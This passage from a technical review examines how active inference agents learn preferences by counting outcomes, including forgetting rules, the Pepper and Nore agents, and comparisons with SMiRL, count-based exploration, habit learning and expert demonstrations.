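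cᵢ ← (1 − ω)cᵢ + η if the agent observed outcome i, and cᵢ ← (1 − ω)cᵢ otherwise.

Another is to shrink only the part of each count above its starting value:

cᵢ ← c₀ + (1 − ω)(cᵢ − c₀), plus η if the agent observed outcome i.

The last is a sliding window, which keeps recent observations in full and drops older ones. The starting counts can stay permanently or drop out once the window is full.

The table shows the chance that an agent chooses B after an unbroken run of A's. The settings are one observation per update, c₀ = η = 1, γ = 1, the mean reading, and either ω = 0.1 or a window of ten observations.

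| A's in a row | No forgetting | Decay towards zero | Decay towards c₀ | Window, starting counts kept | Window, starting counts dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 32% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 4.8% | 11.7% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 50 | 1.9% | 0.05% | 8.4% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.0003% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0 |

When counts decay towards zero, forgetting makes lock-in more likely. A's count levels off at η/ω, which is 10 here, while B's count halves about every seven updates. The agent gradually loses the initial count that kept it open to B, along with its old experience.

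An agent whose counts decay towards zero eventually settles on one outcome permanently, at any policy precision above zero. During a long run of A's, the odds of choosing B fall by a nearly constant factor each time, so the probabilities of choosing B add up to a finite number even if the run never ends. With a policy precision of γ = ½, for example, this agent still settles on one outcome, while an agent that forgets nothing ends up choosing both equally often.

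Agents can take a long time to lock in to one outcome. At γ = 1, the product of the two outcomes' shares is a simple measure of how undecided an agent is. Once the total count has levelled off, the average of this product halves about every 69 observations with ω = 0.1, and about every 6,900 with ω = 0.01. Every agent eventually locks in, but its first observation influences the result slightly less than it would without forgetting. With ω = 0.1, 68% of agents lock in to the outcome they observed first, while without forgetting that outcome ends up ahead in 75% of agents.

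Decay towards zero can also produce extreme preferences from little evidence. With ω = 0.1, an agent that uses the expected logarithm needs only 17 sightings of A to prefer it by 8 nats to an unseen outcome B, compared with 1,674 without decay. An agent that uses the mean needs 55, compared with 2,980. The agent then avoids B as strongly as the hand-designed frozen-lake agent avoids the hole.

Decay towards c₀ limits how strong the preference can become. The favoured count levels off at c₀ + η/ω, or 11 in this example, and the other stays at 1. The preference therefore cannot exceed ln(1 + η/(c₀ω)), which is 2.40 nats at ω = 0.1, and at γ = 1 the agent always has at least a 1 in 12 chance of choosing the less preferred outcome. A preference of 8 nats would require a forgetting rate below about 1 in 2,980.

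The bayesianbandits software library uses a similar correction for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. According to its documentation, plain decay eventually erases the prior, the model's starting assumptions. The library's "stabilized forgetting" restores part of the prior after each step, so the prior's contribution returns to its original size.

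An agent's behaviour under decay towards c₀ also depends on its policy precision, γ. This decay raises the threshold at which one preference starts to sustain itself from γ = 1 to γ = 1 + 2c₀ω/η, or 1.2 in the example. With γ = 1, the agent drifts around indifference, and any lead halves on average about every 41 observations. With γ = 2, it holds one preference for long stretches and makes the other choice about 1% of the time. After one such choice, the chance of another rises to about 4%, so a few of them close together can reverse the preference.

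A sliding window that keeps the starting counts has the same limits as decay towards c₀. In a window of ten observations, each count lies between 1 and 11. If the starting counts drop out, ten A's in a row reduce B's count to zero, and the agent can never choose B again. In practice, the code may keep B possible. For example, the logarithm function in *Active Inference Tutorial Scripts*, by Smith, Friston and Whyte, adds e⁻¹⁶ to its input, so a probability of zero becomes a log preference of −16. An agent with γ = 1 that planned one step ahead would then choose B about once in nine million choices.

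In the 3×3 frozen lake, none of these methods would readily stop an agent from returning to the hole if it plans for all 12 steps it would spend there. Even if the agent remembered only its latest episode, a single fall in that episode would send it back almost every time, and each return would renew the memory.

### A comparison in a windy grid

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Pancham compared several kinds of forgetting experimentally. The agents forgot transition counts, b, which record where each action leads. Pancham fixed their preferences at 10 for the goal, −5 for the starting square and 0 elsewhere. The results are therefore relevant to forgetting in counts generally, but they don't show how forgetting affects learned preferences.

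The agents had to cross a 3×3 or 4×4 grid in a wind that could push them off course or hold them in place. The wind turned by 90 degrees every 16 trials, so old transition counts became misleading. Pancham tested four ways of updating them, each for eight runs of 128 trials:

| Update | What happens to old transition counts | Arrivals at the goal, 3×3 | Arrivals at the goal, 4×4 |
|---|---|---|---|
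| Standard | The agent keeps them all | 383 | 293 |
| Constant rate | They shrink by 10% per trial | 376 | 226 |
| LSTM-style | They shrink by an amount that depends on recent experience | 329 | 190 |
| Memory window | The agent keeps the last 8 trials and the starting counts | 475 | 306 |

An LSTM, or long short-term memory, is a neural network component that learns what to keep and what to discard. Pancham used its equations but couldn't train its weights, because the agent had no correct answers to learn from. As a result, the agent forgot quickly. A transition's starting count of 8 fell to at most 5.8 after one trial in which the agent didn't observe it, compared with 7.2 under the constant rate.

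On the 3×3 grid, agents with the memory window reached the goal 24% more often than standard agents, and their median route was five steps instead of six. They also chose the best first move 66% of the time, compared with 53% for standard agents. Agents reached the goal 479 times with a 4-trial window and 434 times with a 16-trial window, which often mixed experience from two wind directions.

The benefit nearly disappeared on the 4×4 grid, where the goal was six moves away and the agents planned only four moves ahead. At the start, none of their plans could reach the goal, so a better model of the wind did little to help them choose a direction.

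Pancham concludes that a constant forgetting rate harms performance. The evidence is clear on the 4×4 grid, where arrivals fell by 23%, but weak on the 3×3 grid, where they fell by 2% and the number of steps did not differ significantly. Pancham attributes the harm to rare transitions. Under a constant rate, a transition's count approaches the average number of times it occurs per trial, divided by the forgetting rate. If it occurs once in 50 trials, its average count at ω = 0.1 is 0.2. When it occurs, the new observation outweighs the other faded counts, and the agent greatly overestimates the transition's probability.

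The memory window avoided this problem by keeping the starting counts, but unlike the constant rate, it also dropped old trials all at once. The experiment doesn't show which difference mattered more. Pancham suggests setting a minimum for the decaying counts, which would help separate the two explanations, but did not test it.

Forgetting also affects transitions and preferences differently because their starting counts differ. Pancham's starting transition counts described a grid without wind, so an agent that forgot its experience returned to a reasonable model of the world. Flat preference counts describe no goal, so an agent that returns to them becomes indifferent and can form a new preference from whatever it observes next.

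### Conventions for the two rates

In the published tutorial by Smith and colleagues, a larger ω meant less forgetting. They changed the code on August 28, 2024, so that a larger ω means more forgetting, as it does here. If someone copied ω = 0.9 from a model that kept 90% of its counts at each update, the new code would discard 90% of them. With c₀ = η = 1 and decay towards c₀, the strongest possible preference would fall from 2.40 nats to 0.75.

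The same update also prevented counts from falling below their starting values, so that they wouldn't drift implausibly low. This minimum has nearly the same effect as decay towards c₀. With the minimum, the favoured count in the two-outcome example would level off at 10 instead of 11, and the agent would choose the other outcome at least 1 time in 11 instead of 1 in 12.

A floor also limits curiosity when likelihood counts decay. If the counts for a neglected square with three possible scores fell to a total of 0.1, the usual approximation would give one more observation of the score a value of 10 nats. The true value can't exceed ln 3, or 1.10 nats. With a floor, the agent slowly becomes curious again about places it hasn't visited for a while, but not so curious that it disregards everything else.

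The simplified tutorial script uses a single η and a single ω for the whole model. With shared rates, a designer can still make preferences change faster than the likelihood by giving the preferences lower starting counts, as Sajid and colleagues did in the small frozen lake. *Introducing ActiveInference.jl*, which presents a Julia library, describes Dirichlet learning for the entries in the model's five matrices, so designers using that library face the same choices.

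The script that Smith and colleagues use to fit a model to behavioural data restricts both rates to values between 0 and 1. This range excludes the learning rate of 4 in the urn example, although a starting count of 0.25 with η = 1 would have the same effect under the mean. Each rate starts from 0.5, with a prior that puts about 95% of the probability between 0.27 and 0.73. The script can also estimate two fixed numbers for each person, one for how much they dislike losing and one for how much they like winning, but it doesn't estimate learned preferences.

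### Pepper with a short memory

Sajid and colleagues tested what happens when Pepper agents forget their preferences. Five agents that counted latent states kept their preferences for only five episodes. They spent 50 episodes on the 16×16 frozen lake, at the same five levels of volatility as the agents with permanent memory.

The paper's text describes the memory as a sliding window of five episodes, but its parameter table lists a reset of the preferences every five episodes. Once a sliding window is full, the agent always acts on its last five episodes. If the preferences are reset instead, the agent starts again with flat preferences each time and acts on zero to four episodes of experience, or two on average. Over 50 episodes, it then forms ten separate sets of preferences, each of which can depend on new early outcomes.

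It is unclear from the results whether the researchers used a sliding window or a reset. In one agent on the unchanging lake, a preference for latent category 24 slowly gave way to one for category 11, which fits a sliding window. But the entropy of the preferences, a measure of how evenly they were spread, rose in sharp spikes. The researchers attribute these spikes to the overwriting of learned preferences, which fits a reset.

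Exploration peaked at the middle level of volatility when agents had permanent memory, but rose slightly and roughly linearly with volatility when they had short memory. Sajid and colleagues take this as a sign that removing old counts keeps agents exploring. Short memory could also explain why exploration no longer fell at the highest volatility, since five episodes may not be enough to build the strong preferences that drew agents with permanent memory back to the same two places.

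The evidence for more exploration is limited. The trend was slight, there were only five agents, and different starting tiles could again explain some of the difference between the unchanging lake and the others. The researchers also plotted the short-memory agents' latent states on axes fitted to the data from the permanent-memory agents. The states occupied only a small part of this space, with no clear separation between unchanging and changing lakes. We would expect agents that explored more widely to encounter a greater variety of states.

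Pepper's parameter tables don't give the learning rate for preferences, η, which makes both experiments harder to interpret. Every preference count started at 1, but the number of categories and the episode length differed between the experiments. The next table shows what share of the total count would come from experience after one episode if each step added η to one category.

| Preferences over | Categories | Steps per episode | η = 0.1 | η = 1 | η = 4 |
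|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States, frozen lake | 64 | 50 | 7% | 44% | 76% |
| Rewards, frozen lake | 4 | 50 | 56% | 93% | 98% |
| States, TileWorld | 32 | 200 | 38% | 86% | 96% |
| Rewards, TileWorld | 3 | 200 | 87% | 99% | Over 99% |

A learning rate of 0.1 would be slow for states on the frozen lake but fast for rewards in TileWorld. Sajid and colleagues say that TileWorld agents came to prefer grey walls because preferences accumulated quickly, there were few possible states, and the model predicted future views well. A lower learning rate might therefore have weakened this preference, but they did not report a comparison.

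The short-memory results may help estimate the missing learning rate, η. The paper gives the entropy of the state preferences as about 0.5 nats, which is low for 64 categories, since flat preferences would have an entropy of ln 64, or 4.16 nats. With η = 1, five episodes add 250 counts to a starting total of 64. Even if every observation fell into the same category, the entropy of the mean preferences would be 1.33 nats. With η = 4, it could fall to 0.47 nats. Either the agents learned much faster than one count per observation, or the reported figure measures something else, such as the increase in entropy over the agents with permanent memory.

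## How do other ways of forming goals without rewards compare?

An agent that learns preferences by counting outcomes turns the results of its own behaviour into goals. Other methods work mostly the same way but change one part: what the agent counts, whose experience it uses, or whether it seeks or avoids whatever has a high count.

| Method | What the agent learns | From what data | Typical behaviour |
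|---|---|---|---|
| Preference counting | How often each outcome has occurred | Its own past episodes | Returns to common outcomes |
| Surprise minimisation | How common each state is | Its own current episode | Stabilises its surroundings, or stays put |
| Count-based exploration | How often it has met each state | All its experience | Goes where it has been least |
| Habit learning | How often it has followed each policy | Its own past choices | Repeats the same actions |
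| Nore | Preferences over latent states | Real and imagined memories | Keeps changing its preferences |
| Demonstrations | What an expert observes next | An expert's runs | Follows the expert's course |
| Hand-set goals | How the world works, but no goals | Its own experience | Heads for the designer's target |

### Surprise minimisation

The closest parallel to preference counting comes from reinforcement learning. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents to seek familiar states. SMiRL stands for surprise minimising reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent fits a probability density p to the states it has met so far in the episode, and its reward for reaching the next state s is

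r(s) = ln p(s).

If the states were a short list of categories, p would be each category's share of the steps so far. The reward would then be the logarithm of the mean preference computed from starting counts of zero, so the two methods value a familiar state in almost the same way.

They differ in how the agent uses that value. SMiRL discards the density at the end of each episode, so the agent carries no favourite state into the next one. The agent does keep a policy, in the reinforcement learning sense of a rule for choosing actions. A neural network learns this policy over many episodes. It receives the current density as an input and learns to maximise the total reward for the episode, so it can account for how the agent's actions will change the density.

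Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps. In a hallway, the agent sees ten different views equally often, and in a quiet room ten steps away it always sees an eleventh. With starting counts of 1, the log probabilities add up to about −244 nats if the agent stays in the hallway and −77 if it walks to the room and stays there. A fully trained SMiRL agent would go to the room. A preference-counting agent that spent its first episode in the hallway has a count of 11 for each hallway view and 1 for the room's view. It holds these counts fixed while it plans, so it prefers each hallway view to the room's by 2.40 nats, and only curiosity could lead it to the room.

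Berseth and colleagues tested SMiRL in worlds that become disordered unless the agent intervenes. One was Tetris on a small 4×10 board. The density recorded how often each cell had been occupied, so the most predictable board was one the agent kept clear. After 3,000 epochs of training, the agent played without dying and matched an agent rewarded for survival. Agents trained with two novelty-seeking methods got worse with training because they piled up blocks in increasingly varied patterns.

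In the shooting game Doom, SMiRL agents learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to keep its footing on a pedestal while the researchers pushed it and threw boxes at it.

The researchers also estimated the entropy of the states that different agents visited, which is high when the states are varied and unpredictable. They averaged three runs for each entry:

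| Game | SMiRL | Random actions | Novelty-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 5.2 | 17.1 | 18.6 |
| Doom, *DefendTheLine* | −23.4 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Assault | 124.9 | 181.8 | 193.1 |
| Berzerk | 177.1 | 180.0 | 197.2 |
| River Raid | 274.9 | 269.1 | 264.4 |

(Entropy can be negative when the states are continuous.) In Tetris and Doom, random play is about as disordered as deliberate novelty-seeking, and SMiRL removes much of this disorder. In Berzerk it removes hardly any, and in River Raid its states are slightly more varied than those of random play. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do poorly in most Atari games for this reason.

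The good results also depended on when episodes ended. In Doom, agents learned to get themselves killed as soon as possible because this returned them to a familiar starting position, so the researchers made them invulnerable during training. In Tetris, an agent could lose quickly by stacking every piece in one tower, so the researchers let the episode continue on a fresh board after each loss. Episode endings also affected the frozen-lake agents, which learned to prefer the hole because the simulation kept recording it after they fell in.

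### Switching between seeking and avoiding surprise

In a quiet world, a surprise-minimising agent can succeed by doing nothing, which is known as the dark-room problem. A surprise-seeking agent can instead be drawn to random noise, which never stops being surprising. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) finds that an agent rewarded for surprise has a reason to keep a random display running even when it has nothing left to learn from it. The epistemic value in G avoids this problem as long as the agent's model treats the display as random, because watching it then provides no information about hidden states or parameters.

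*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) gave one agent two policies that take turns. The Control policy earns the SMiRL reward, calculated from observations, and the Explore policy earns the negative of what Control earns on its next turn. Explore therefore learns to leave the agent in situations that are hard for Control to make predictable. In a grid of four rooms, some dark and some with randomly flashing lights, the agent eventually visited every room. Control first learned to retreat to a dark room, then Explore learned to go back to the lights, and then Control learned to lock the door.

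Plain SMiRL agents stayed in the dark rooms or turned to face a wall. Similarly, Sajid and colleagues' Pepper agents stayed beside a grey wall in TileWorld if they started there.

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent choose a direction for each episode. The choice depends on how far each direction moves the entropy H of the agent's states away from the level that random actions produce:

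feedback = |H − H_random| / H_random.

In Berseth and colleagues' figures for Tetris, minimising surprise changes the entropy by 70% and seeking novelty changes it by 9%, so under this rule the agent would minimise surprise. Their figures for the Atari game Gravitar are 16% and 18%, so there the agent would narrowly favour novelty.

Hugessen and colleagues tested the method in a maze, where only surprise-seeking agents found the exit, and in a field of randomly moving butterflies. Catching a butterfly stops it moving, which reduces surprise. On a 32×32 field, the adaptive agent settled on minimising surprise and caught more than half of the butterflies. On a 10×10 field, an agent moving at random already caught most of them, and the adaptive agent settled on avoiding them. The rule selects whichever kind of surprise the agent can control best, which in the small field was unrelated to the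 task.

These methods are also sensitive to details of training. In the Atari game Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, Fickinger and colleagues found that SMiRL scored highest of the methods they tested. Hugessen and colleagues' surprise-minimising agent scored zero in the same game. The two groups used different learning algorithms, which may account for some of the difference.

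*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) uses the small maze and butterfly field to test a single objective that should work in both without a choice of direction. Preference-counting agents also seek both information and familiar outcomes, but G adds the two at every step, and no separate rule checks which one is working.

### Count-based exploration

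Reinforcement learning researchers have long used counts for the opposite purpose, to make agents seek novelty. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) traces this use of visit counts to work by Strehl and Littman in 2008 and Bellemare and colleagues in 2016. In the version that *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* examines, an agent that has observed an outcome N times receives a reward of 1/√(N + 1) for observing it again.

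| Earlier sightings | Exploration bonus | Log preference over an unseen outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 1.79 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 4.62 |

The last column uses the mean reading with starting counts of 1. In the two-outcome urn, an agent that always chose the larger bonus would try A, then B, and its two counts would never differ by more than one. Early luck would have no lasting effect, but the agent would also never settle on either outcome, so engineers usually add the bonus to an ordinary reward that eventually outweighs it.

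An active inference agent already does a form of count-based exploration, since the novelty term in G falls as the likelihood counts grow. But novelty falls in proportion to 1/N, while the count-based exploration bonus falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√N. Kandemir and Çelikok propose a square-root correction that would make the two fall at the same rate.

Adding the exploration bonus to a preference-counting agent would not stop it from settling. After one sighting of A, the bonus for the unseen outcome B is 0.29 higher, but the agent prefers A by 0.69 nats. A designer would have to multiply the bonus by 2.4 to cancel this preference. The required multiplier would reach 5.1 after 100 sightings and keep rising, because the preference, unlike the bonus, has no maximum.

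The two kinds of count combine better in SMiRL. Berseth and colleagues built a haunted house in which enemies chase the agent until it finds a safe room. The doors change position in every episode, so the search is surprising at first. SMiRL alone did not explore enough to reach the room, but it did with a count-based bonus. The trained agent accepted more surprise early in the episode to have much less later. The counts for the bonus covered all of training, while the density covered only the current episode, so a state could be new in training and still become familiar within the episode. A novelty bonus also improved the humanoid's gait on a treadmill, but it made no difference on the cliff or the pedestal, where SMiRL already did well.

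### Habits

Habit learning applies the same addition rule as preference counting, but to policies. Its effects are hard to tell apart from those of a learned preference until something blocks the agent's usual route.

Suppose an agent in a hall can take a left corridor to the cold room, take a right corridor to the same room, or stay where it is. It has nothing left to learn, all its counts start at 1, and γ is 1. It has gone left ten times and counted one outcome per trip. A habit-learning agent now has policy counts of 11 for left, 1 for right and 1 for staying. A preference-counting agent has outcome counts of 11 for the cold room and 1 for the hall. Then a barrier blocks the left corridor, and the agent knows that going left will now leave it in the hall.

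| Agent | Left | Right | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit counts, open corridor | 85% | 8% | 8% |
| Preference counts, open corridor | 48% | 48% | 4% |
| Habit counts, barrier | 85% | 8% | 8% |
| Preference counts, barrier | 8% | 85% | 8% |
| Both kinds of count, barrier | 48% | 48% | 4% |

The habit-learning agent keeps walking into the barrier, and each attempt strengthens the habit because the rule counts the policy regardless of the outcome. The preference-counting agent takes the other corridor. An agent with both kinds of count is equally likely to walk into the barrier or take the other corridor.

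The open corridor also distinguishes these methods. An agent that only counts outcomes has no reason to favour the left corridor over the right, however often it has used the left one. If an agent always returns to the same place by the same route when another route is equally good, the repetition suggests a habit or a fixed tie-breaking rule as well as a preference for that place.

### Nore

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2022) designed Nore (from "non-reinforced") to produce preferences that keep an agent exploring. They compare it with Pepper, which they describe as a Hebbian mechanism. They draw on human psychology, in which people come to prefer options they have seen often and options they have paid attention to. Pepper imitates the effect of exposure, and Nore imitates the effect of attention.

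A Nore agent learns a world model in advance, as a Pepper agent does, and the researchers then freeze it. After each episode, the agent updates its preferences in two stages:

1. It keeps a random 30% of its real experience and mixes in imagined experience, which it generates by running its world model towards states that promise a lot of information.
2. One neural network selects from these memories, and another decides how much of the selection to store. The old preferences fade by a fixed factor, and the agent adds the stored part.

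A Nore agent trains both networks to maximise the entropy of its preferences, which favours spreading preference over many states. It can also come to prefer a state it has only imagined. Pepper has no entropy objective and can only count what the agent has encountered.

The researchers compared the two methods on the frozen lake, using 64 categories of latent state, 50 episodes of 100 steps and five levels of volatility. On an unchanging map, the example Pepper agent kept reinforcing the categories it had met often, while the Nore agent's preferences were still shifting in the last episode. Nore agents explored more than Pepper agents at volatility levels of 50% and 75%, measured by the Hausdorff distance. When the map changed at every step, Pepper agents developed two favourite places, but Nore agents didn't.

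The entropy target makes these results less surprising. Flat preferences have the highest entropy, and an agent with flat preferences explores without any preference learning. To show that Nore adds something, the researchers would need to find that its agents explore differently from agents that keep a flat C. They also ran agents with the standard form of G, but they mainly compare Nore's results with Pepper's.

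### Learning from an expert

An agent can also learn its preferences from an expert's behaviour. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) trained a neural network on 5,000 pairs of consecutive observations from expert runs to estimate the probability of the expert's next observation given the current one. The agent used the logarithm of this probability as the extrinsic part of its reward.

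Making the preference depend on the current observation matters in tasks such as MountainCar, where an underpowered car must back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. A fixed preference for the summit penalises the car for backing away from it. Agents with that preference learned little, while agents with the expert's preferences learned the task. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, a fixed preference also worked, but more slowly.

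The expert-based agents did better than maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method for inferring rewards from demonstrations. They did about as well as direct imitation of the expert's actions on MountainCar, but worse on CartPole. The epistemic term made little difference to the results, though agents on CartPole learned faster at first without it. Shin and colleagues suggest that the term is unreliable until the agent has learned a reasonable world model.

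An agent could also use the counting rule to learn preferences from demonstrations. Suppose an expert goes straight to the Frisbee in 100 episodes on the 3×3 lake. The expert observes 300 neutral and 1,200 positive scores, so an agent that started with these counts would prefer the positive score to the negative one by 7.09 nats, close to the 8 nats that Sajid and colleagues set by hand. One trip straight to the hole would add 12 negative scores and cut the gap to 4.53 nats, which is still a strong preference. Berseth and colleagues did something similar with SMiRL. They filled the density with pictures of a box or a checkerboard before a game of Tetris began, and the agent arranged its blocks to match.

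With demonstrations, the agent's favourite outcome no longer depends on what it meets first. But only the learner does without rewards. Shin and colleagues took their expert runs from a public collection of reinforcement learning agents, which had learned from rewards the game designers wrote.

### Goals set by hand

Torresan and colleagues provide a comparison with agents that learn only how the world works. Intermediate targets made their agents more reliable, but the agents learned less about the grid. Without such targets, agents spent about 15% of their time at the goal with soft preferences and 14.2% with hard ones.

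The researchers trace some of the mistakes to the risk term in G, which measures how far the expected outcomes are from the preferred ones. A plan with an unknown result can have a lower risk than one the agent knows will fail. The next table gives this risk in nats for one step on a grid of nine squares. The hard goal puts a probability of 0.92 on the favourite square and 0.01 on each of the others. The counted preference comes from ten sightings of the favourite, with starting counts of 1.

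| What the agent expects | Hard goal | Counted preference |
|---|---|---|
| It will certainly reach the favourite square | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| It could end up on any square | 1.91 | 0.48 |
| It will certainly reach a different square | 4.61 | 2.94 |

With the hard goal, an untried plan looks better than a known failure but worse than a known success. Torresan and colleagues' agents therefore sometimes favoured failing plans they had rarely tried, and learned from carrying them out. With the counted preference, an untried plan has a slightly lower risk than a guaranteed return to the favourite until the eleventh sighting, when the order reverses. Mild learned preferences can therefore encourage exploration for a while, in addition to the novelty terms.

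An agent that keeps separate preference counts for each time step may eventually form intermediate targets. If it counts positions and repeats one route often enough, the counts for each step will concentrate on a single square, much like the hard step-by-step goals in the grid experiment. Judging by Torresan and colleagues' results, such an agent would follow its route reliably but learn little about the alternatives.

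## Does counting outcomes amount to learning a preference?

Counting gives an agent a preference, because the counts guide its choices. It is less clear that the agent has learned what it wants, because an agent that starts with flat counts has no existing wants to discover. Proponents reply that it can learn what it wants from its own behaviour.

### The case for self-evidencing

Proponents call this process self-evidencing. Fisher and Hohwy (2024) explain in *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* that a self-evidencing agent seeks observations that support its own model, including its beliefs about the states it usually occupies. They compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. Someone who predicts that they are drinking coffee when they aren't can make the prediction true by fetching a cup.

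In the frozen-lake paper, Sajid and colleagues apply the idea to agents that have to learn from their own behaviour which states are typical of them. This is why the researchers count agents that seek out holes as successes.

Sajid and colleagues also object that the usual notion of reward is circular. Reinforcement learning defines a reward as an outcome that reinforces behaviour, so saying that someone keeps going to the café because coffee is rewarding explains little. They would replace rewards with a description of how the agent wishes to behave, which the agent can learn from how often it encounters each outcome. Two agents in the same environment can then find different outcomes rewarding.

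People seem to do something similar. In *Controlled Optimism* (2020), Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark write that we often infer our values and goals from our actions. Learned preferences don't have to serve a person well. In the Pepper paper, Sajid and colleagues mention kleptomania as a case where preferences conflict with a person's objective goals.

The frozen-lake paper makes a stronger claim, that learned preferences support an agent's viability because they are for outcomes the agent can achieve. This doesn't follow. Suppose a robot observes its battery charge as high for two steps a day, medium for three and low for five, and someone recharges it every night. If each count starts at 1, the counts after 30 days are (61, 91, 151), and the robot prefers a low charge to a high one by 0.91 nats. It can achieve a low charge, but it keeps running only because someone recharges it. The frozen-lake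 simulation has no variable for health or survival, so it can't test the claim.

### Preferences as a target

In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues keep preferences out of the agent's model of the world. They use a forecast distribution for what the agent expects under each policy and a separate target distribution for what it aims to reach. They argue that an agent's preferences are not the same as the outcome probabilities its model already implies.

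They also prove that mixing the two can leave an agent unable to want anything it doesn't expect. Let P(s) be the states the agent expects and P(s given C) the states it prefers. Suppose its preferences share the model's likelihood, P(o given s), and also its posterior, P(s given o). Writing both posteriors with Bayes' rule gives

P(o given s) × P(s) / P(o) = P(o given s) × P(s given C) / P(o given C).

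The likelihood cancels, and for any particular outcome, P(o) and P(o given C) are constants, so P(s) is proportional to P(s given C). Both distributions sum to one, so they must be equal. Champion and colleagues trace this problem to an older presentation of active inference and say that more recent ones avoid it.

If C is a target, observations can't be evidence about what it should be. Bayes' rule favours whichever distribution best predicted the data, and a target doesn't predict anything. The derivation of the count update avoids this problem by assuming that outcomes are drawn from C, which treats C as a forecast.

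On the target view, the count update is a design choice. A designer could just as easily add 1 to every count except that of the observed outcome. After five sightings of cold, the counts for warm, cold and mild would then go from (1, 1, 1) to (6, 1, 6), and the agent would avoid cold. The observations give no reason to choose one rule over the other.

*Introducing ActiveInference.jl* instead describes preferences as "immutable prior expectations" that the agent fulfils by acting. On this view, preferences are predictions, but experience doesn't change them.

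Fixed predictions can be useful because they make an agent act. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), point out that an agent can resolve a mismatch between its prediction and the world by changing either one. A thirsty agent could stop predicting that it will drink, but if it can't revise that prediction, it has to find water. Sun and Firestone doubt that human predictions are this rigid, since people go without water during a religious fast or when they learn that the water is unsafe.

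Counting agents fall between these positions. They keep C fixed during an episode, so they have to act on it, and they revise it afterwards. Suppose an agent has counts of 11 for warm and 1 for cold when the door to the warm room jams. At first it looks for another way in. After ten observations of cold it is indifferent, and after eleven it prefers cold. Van de Cruys and colleagues describe a similar change in a child who sees herself as a maths whiz, finds that she isn't very good at it, and lowers her expectations.

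Champion and colleagues leave open whether preferences learned by counting are compatible with the agent's likelihood. In their example, an outcome has probability 0.6 in one hidden state and 0.4 in the other, so any mixture of the two states produces it between 40% and 60% of the time. A preference for seeing it 80% of the time is incompatible with this likelihood, because the agent would have to give the states probabilities of 2 and −1.

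Counted preferences should meet this condition in the long run if the agent's likelihood is correct, because the outcomes it observes come from some mixture of the states. Early on, they often fail to meet it. If each observation is equally likely to come from either state and the counts start at 1, the mean preference is outside the range 34% of the time after ten observations and 3.5% of the time after 100. Failing the condition causes trouble only when an agent needs preferences over both states and outcomes. Champion and colleagues note that standard agents, which use one or the other, can plan without difficulty.

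### A forecast that makes itself true

Champion and colleagues accept that the target and the model's own prediction of outcomes might coincide in a steady state. In the urn model with γ = 1 and η = 1, the two coincide from the start. An agent with counts of (3, 1) has a mean preference of 0.75 for outcome A and chooses A with probability 0.75. Its preference is therefore a correct forecast of its next outcome, and remains so after every update.

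This is the best case for calling the process learning, since the agent follows Bayes' rule and ends up with an accurate belief about itself. But the match depends on the policy precision:

| Policy precision | Mean preference for A | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| γ = ½ | 75% | 63% |
| γ = 1 | 75% | 75% |
| γ = 2 | 75% | 90% |
| γ = 4 | 75% | 99% |

Even at γ = 1, the forecast is accurate only because the agent acts on it. Suppose someone changes the counts from (3, 1) to (1, 3). The agent now forecasts A with probability 0.25 and chooses A with probability 0.25, so the new forecast is as accurate as the old one. Later observations don't tend to undo this change, whereas they would tend to correct likelihood counts that someone had tampered with.

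An accurate forecast also doesn't make the outcome good for the agent. Suppose A is finding food and B is getting hurt. One agent finds food 90% of the time and another gets hurt 90% of the time, and each has preferences that match those frequencies. Both forecasts are correct, and both agents have an average surprise of 0.33 nats per episode, because swapping the names of the two outcomes leaves every equation unchanged.

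Fisher and Hohwy accept that self-evidencing is neutral in this way. They write that an agent can wish for doom and gloom and then seek out observations that fulfil the wish. They add that reality limits wishful thinking, because someone who expects coffee where there is none will keep encountering errors. This rules out preferences for things the agent can't get, but the agent can still come to prefer harmful things it can get.

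If counting let an agent learn about itself from its behaviour, then counting should recover a preference the agent already has. Suppose an agent has a fixed preference for warmth and always turns on a heater, which works only three times in ten. Without the heater, the room is always cold. Over 100 episodes, the agent observes warmth about 30 times and cold about 70 times.

If the agent now replaces its fixed preference with counts of these outcomes, the counts are 31 for warm and 71 for cold. It then prefers cold by 0.83 nats, and at γ = 1 it leaves the heater off 56% of the time. Anyone watching would have concluded that the agent preferred warmth, because it kept choosing the only action that could make it warm. The counts include only the outcomes, not the actions the agent could have taken instead.

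Counting also brings back a problem that separating forecasts from targets would solve. *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) describes a person who predicts that they will drink too much on a night out, and so takes less cash and asks friends to keep watch. If predictions worked as goals, this prediction would make the person drink more. An agent with a separate target can predict heavy drinking and still act to prevent it.

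Suppose such an agent starts with preference counts of 1 for heavy drinking and 4 for moderation. If seven of its next ten nights out end in heavy drinking, the counts become 8 and 7. The agent now slightly prefers heavy drinking, which it was trying to prevent, only because it happened so often.

### The dark room

Critics also argue that active inference faces the dark-room problem, in which an agent avoids surprise by doing nothing. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the problem as a conversation. Thornton, who plays the information theorist, considers an agent whose probabilities are the frequencies of the data it has received. Thornton argues that such an agent should go to the nearest dark room and never move again.

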